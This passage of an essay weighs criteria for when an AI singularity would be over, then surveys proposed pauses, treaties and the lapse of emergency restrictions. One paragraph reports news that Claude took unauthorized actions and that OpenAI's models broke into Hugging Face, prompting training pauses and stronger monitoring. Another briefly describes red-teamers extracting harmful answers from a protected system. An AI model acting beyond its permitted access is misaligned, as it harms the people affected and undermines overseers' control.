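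The same reader suggested that competitive markets and taxes on the harm firms do to others might be enough. Another reader replied that even a perfect market guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, and that one very rich person and eight billion miserable ones could satisfy that condition. The first reader agreed that governments would also have to redistribute wealth, but thought present institutions might manage this and were at least a good place to start.

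*Mapping Positive Visions* points out that a viatopia also runs into the lock-in paradox, because preventing catastrophes may require permanent decisions about world government, space and AI. It is unclear, too, who would decide that people had thought for long enough. MacAskill admits that his list is provisional and promises to describe a viatopia more concretely in later essays. For now the idea is easy to agree with, partly because it doesn't specify who would have to give up power.

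Even a cautious route would greatly change daily life. Rodriguez and Cox present a July 2026 interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* about a plan to slow AI down, spread its power widely and keep the change reversible. Under this plan, the economy would still roughly double every year. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work, and people would be trying to choose a future for the galaxy soon after losing their jobs.

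### Where the descriptions agree and conflict

In nearly all these worlds, machines or copied minds do the important work and total wealth is enormous. The exceptions are worlds where people hold technology back or destroy themselves first. Nearly all the pleasant worlds also need someone strong enough to enforce a rule, whether it protects property, a border or the right to leave, or limits copying. Few of the descriptions explain how people would reach these worlds. *Mapping Positive Visions* argues that this leaves out the part people could most easily act on, because choices made during the transition, before it is settled who holds power, will determine which of these worlds they end up in.

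They contradict one another on almost everything else.

| Question | One answer | The opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is a typical mind rich? | Yes, in the solved world | No, in the emulation society |
| Does one power rule? | Yes, under a dictator or gatekeeper | No, in the libertarian utopia and under liberal pluralism |
| Is the arrangement final? | Yes, after a cosmic bargain | No, in a viatopia |
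| Do the leading minds descend from human ones? | Yes, under integration | No, under inferiority and isolation |
| Does competition continue? | Yes, among ems and locusts | Hardly, in the solved world, except for status |

Some of these contradictions come from different assumptions about technology, but the one about wealth mostly doesn't. The solved world and the emulation society could have the same computers and sunlight. They differ because the emulation society lets anybody copy a mind and put it to work. A rule against this would have to hold everywhere, since after 33 months a single mind that doubled its numbers every month would have more copies than there are people on Earth.

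## Where the criteria give different answers

This section applies the five criteria to five simplified futures. Two people who knew every fact about one of these futures could still disagree about whether the singularity was over if they used different criteria.

| Is the singularity over? | Progress levels off | Growth settles | The course is fixed | Humans can't steer | Merger or succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
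| **Open plateau:** capability levels off while people still govern and still disagree | Yes | Yes, after a delay | No | No | No |
| **Lost influence:** capability keeps rising after human influence has drained away | No | Only if the rise is steady | Only if one set of values has won | Yes | Yes, if the machines count as successors |
| **Treaty halt:** governments stop progress far below any ceiling | On the graph, yes | Yes, after a delay | No | No | No |
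| **Monthly doubling:** uploads and AIs outnumber humans, and the economy doubles every month | No | Yes | Not necessarily | Probably, unless uploads count as human | Yes, if the new minds lead |
| **Permanent ruler:** capability levels off under one human who can't be removed | Yes | Yes, after a delay | Yes | No | No |

In the open plateau case, the machines have stopped improving, so the acceleration is over. The economy may take longer to settle, because firms need years to put even a finished technology to use. But voters could still choose very different futures, and no one has replaced them, so by the other three criteria the important change hasn't happened yet.

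If people have lost their influence, the singularity is over by the steering criterion but may be at its height by the growth criteria. The future course might still be undecided if rival machines are competing to set it. It is also unclear whether anyone has taken over humanity's leading role, because institutions can slip out of people's control without any machine taking charge.

Under the treaty, the curve is flat, but only because governments are holding it down. People are steering more firmly than ever.

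If the economy settled into doubling every month, Hanson would say the transition was over, while someone waiting for output to plateau would say it had hardly begun. They wouldn't disagree for long, because growth that fast would soon run into physical limits.

The future with a permanent ruler satisfies three criteria, and no other future satisfies that many without conditions. Yet hardly anyone would want to live in it, and although a human would still be in control, only one person would have that control.

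### What would change people's minds

The open plateau and the permanent ruler could have identical graphs of capability and income. Someone who defines a singularity by growth must therefore say it is over in both worlds or in neither. Those who define it by who makes the decisions would distinguish the two, because an election could still change everything in the open plateau, while nothing could under the permanent ruler. The disagreement is partly about what "singularity" means, but evidence could change minds on both sides. If machines stopped improving and twenty years of revolutions followed, with no new inventions behind them, a fair-minded supporter of the growth definition would have to admit that the upheaval had outlasted the acceleration. If some countries handed most decisions to AI and others didn't, but people in both ended up living in much the same way because competition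 left neither group much choice, supporters of the control definition would have reason to think that growth had mattered more.

People also disagree about whether any society can stay stable for very long. If none can, the course of the future will never be fixed. Engineers could test part of this by giving an AI judge ten thousand years' worth of new cases, which would take ten years at a thousand times human speed, and comparing its rulings with those of a fresh copy. If the rulings hadn't drifted, even when others tried to corrupt the judge, sceptics like Hanson should become less sceptical. If every such judge drifted within a few simulated centuries, people who believe in permanent stability should give up that belief, at least for regimes that keep learning. Stability also depends on the height of the plateau, because a ruler whose machines stopped improving far below the physical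 limits, as Ord thinks they might, could lose to a rival who found a better kind of machine.

Evidence is least useful for deciding whether successors count as us. Someone who regards machines as heirs because they share human values should change her mind if the machines, left to themselves, pursued nothing that people care about. Someone who expects to survive as an upload should worry if neuroscientists found that living neurons do something no computer can copy. But someone who thinks she is her living body has no reason to be persuaded by anything an upload says or does.

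Finally, some people think that an end must be irreversible. Historians don't usually require this. They say that the fighting on the Western Front ended in November 1918, though the armistice was at first a 36-day truce and another war began 21 years later. Even someone who accepts reversible endings should hesitate to call a pause the end of the singularity if unused improvements were piling up, because growth might then resume faster than it had stopped. If the pause lasted so long, and changed so much, that any later acceleration would have different causes, those who require irreversibility might also agree that the singularity had ended.

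### Four tests of the criteria

A useful criterion would mark an end that people could observe, that wouldn't be undone, that didn't depend on anyone's values, and that didn't come before the fastest change.

| Criterion | Can people observe it? | Could it be reversed? | Does it depend on values? | Could it come before the fastest change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress levels off | Yes, some time afterwards | Yes, short of technological maturity | Hardly, apart from the choice of scale | Only if growth resumes |
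| Growth settles | Yes, after several doublings | Yes, by a faster growth mode | Hardly | Yes, if speed means the amount added each month |
| The course is fixed | Only indirectly | No, by definition | Somewhat, since people must decide which features matter | Yes |
| Humans can't steer | By trying to take decisions back | No, on a strict definition | Somewhat, since people must decide which humans count | Yes |
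| Merger or succession | Partly, by counting minds | Hardly, once no biological humans remain | Heavily | Yes |

The growth criteria do well on observation and values but badly on permanence. The fixed course and the loss of steering are permanent by definition, but that makes them harder to confirm, because people could wrongly believe they had passed the point of no return. Technological maturity comes closest to passing all four tests, but a civilisation might never know it had got there.

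The last column matters most to people living at the time. Under Bostrom's track hypothesis, for example, nearly all the visible change would come after the course was fixed. Telling people then that the singularity was over would be accurate by the fixed-course criterion but very misleading about what was coming.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that people could see the fastest change approaching. In its model, discoveries arrive at random and each one speeds up the next. The time left until growth becomes infinite, measured in units of the current pace of discovery, always has the same probability distribution. Even a forecaster who knew every parameter exactly therefore couldn't reduce her relative uncertainty about how much time was left. Suppose she expects infinite growth in 6 to 18 months. By the time discoveries come ten times as fast, she will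 expect it in about 18 to 55 days, and the latest date will still be three times as far off as the earliest. Her forecast will be much more precise in calendar terms, but few legislatures could do much in the time left. Real growth would depart from the model before becoming infinite, so the result applies only to the run-up.

### A period to get through

None of the five criteria quite captures the hope of people who see the singularity as a dangerous stage that humanity has to survive. The best-known recent statement of this view is Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". Amodei calls the present "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". For him, adulthood would be a civilisation that has dealt with the risks and uses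 AI to improve everyone's lives.

He sorts the risks into five groups: AI systems that turn against people, terrorists who use AI to kill, dictators or companies that use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast progress. For the last group, he assumes people have already dealt with the other four, and he still expects a century of scientific progress in a decade to bring new problems. So adulthood doesn't require growth to level off. It is closer to Ord's existential security, but it also requires people to use their safety well.

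By that standard, the singularity isn't clearly over in any of the five futures. People on the open plateau might still have weapons they can't control. Lost influence and the permanent ruler are outcomes Amodei wants to prevent. A treaty would prolong adolescence. The monthly economy might be safe or terrible.

Amodei doesn't give a test for adulthood. Ordinary adolescence has no sharp end either, so lawmakers set a legal age of adulthood. Age is easy to check, but people mature at very different ages. Governments that restrict AI also have to choose between a fixed date and a test of maturity, which would be harder to check.

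### Whether a treaty halt is an end

In January, Amodei thought stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. By 12 September he and Altman were calling for a slowdown, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). In December he said he would support a pause only if it was global, verifiable and included China, as *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported. He was still worried about enforcement, but he now treated it as a condition for a pause instead of a reason to rule one out.

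*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so nobody could legally train it again. The coalition would also track AI chips and restrict research towards superintelligence. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

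Whether this would be an end depends heavily on the restrictions on research. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a limit on computing power alone wouldn't stop progress, because algorithms and training data would keep improving. If better algorithms doubled what each operation could achieve every year, then after ten years a training run at the limit would achieve as much as a thousand such runs today. Capability under the treaty would then grow at a steady rate, so the singularity would be over by Hanson's criterion but not by the levelling-off criterion.

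There is a precedent for calling a deliberate halt an end. The human population stopped accelerating because parents wanted fewer children, and nobody calls that an interruption. But most of those parents didn't want more children than they had, whereas AI companies halted by a treaty would have a strong motive to resume. Finke notes that if they expected the treaty to expire, they could spend its last years preparing for a larger effort. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and their guns. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the treaty, which lapsed two years later, and the great powers went back to building bigger battleships.

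A treaty halt is therefore best described as an interruption while it lasts. If people later resumed development slowly enough for society to keep up, historians might say that the singularity had ended on the day the treaty took effect, even though its signatories could not have known this. The truce of 1918 likewise came to be seen in hindsight as the end of the First World War.

### How proposed pauses would end

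Most plans for a pause cover how to start it much more fully than how to end it. According to The Irish Times (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that a meaningful pause would need rules on what would trigger or lift it and on who would oversee it.

Two companies soon tried small pauses of their own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company committed to stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic paused some of its training until it had installed real-time monitoring and strengthened the sealed environments in which its models run.

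Sanders and Casar's bill in the American Congress, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so a strict regulator might decide that some existing models were already illegal. The pause, by contrast, could end too easily, because a government can set up an agency and publish rules without making AI any safer. The agency would then have to make AI safer by refusing to approve dangerous systems.

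The Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement in October 2025, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence with two conditions for lifting it.

| Proposal | What people would have to stop | When they could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | After a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global project under international monitoring |
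| Future of Life Institute | Developing superintelligence | After broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| Sanders and Casar, ban | Developing superintelligence | Never |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Developing other advanced AI | Once a federal agency and its rules exist |
| Finke | Training above a limit on computing power | After five years, on conditions agreed in the meantime |

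Finke looked for models in treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, germ warfare and the environment. None specified the conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly covered what happens when a country wants to leave early.

He graded seven kinds of exit condition. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is a much better guide, but harder to verify. In one experiment he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours in total attacking a protected AI system, and no single tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days, so a treaty that had ended after the first test would have ended too soon.

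A period without accidents would also be weak evidence, since systems kept below a limit may reveal little about those above it. Finke adds that anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose.

He recommends that a new organisation spend the first five years working out the conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If countries couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Any country could leave in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. The notice period is that long partly because the fastest anyone has built a large AI data centre so far is about four months, and the members would need time to respond to an outsider building one.

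If countries couldn't agree under Finke's plan, they might lose the treaty, but if scientists couldn't agree under the Future of Life Institute's statement, the prohibition would stay in force. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone will prefer the Institute's approach, while those who think delay will lead to millions of deaths, or who fear permanent emergency powers, will prefer Finke's.

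### When emergency restrictions should lapse

If a legislature wrote that its restrictions on AI would lapse "when the singularity is over", the effect would depend on the criterion. If the phrase meant that progress had levelled off, a law that succeeded in pausing progress would lapse as a result. If it meant that growth had become steady, the restrictions could lapse while the economy was doubling every month.

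The political criteria would be worse for deciding when to end restrictions. If restrictions lasted until the future was fixed, they would stay in force as long as people were free to disagree, and a permanent ruler could lift them. If they lasted until humans could no longer steer events, they would lapse when nobody could restore them. If they lasted until people had merged with machines, those who had merged might themselves decide that the merger was complete.

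It would be safer to leave the singularity out of the law and make lifting a restriction depend on whether the particular danger has fallen, and whether people could restore the restriction if lifting it proved to be a mistake. Finke's treaty would raise the limit on computing power in steps, so governments could see what happened after each one. But they could go back a step only if they still controlled the new models. Once a company had published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone could keep a copy.

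Different measures should also end at different times. Payments to people who had lost their jobs to AI should depend on whether they could earn a living, which might still be impossible long after the technology had levelled off and become safe. Powers to inspect computers and question researchers would have to last as long as any limit on training, because nobody could enforce the limit without inspecting chips. A would-be dictator could misuse those powers, which is a reason to end them early. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course is riskier. Legislators could at least make themselves vote on the powers again every year.
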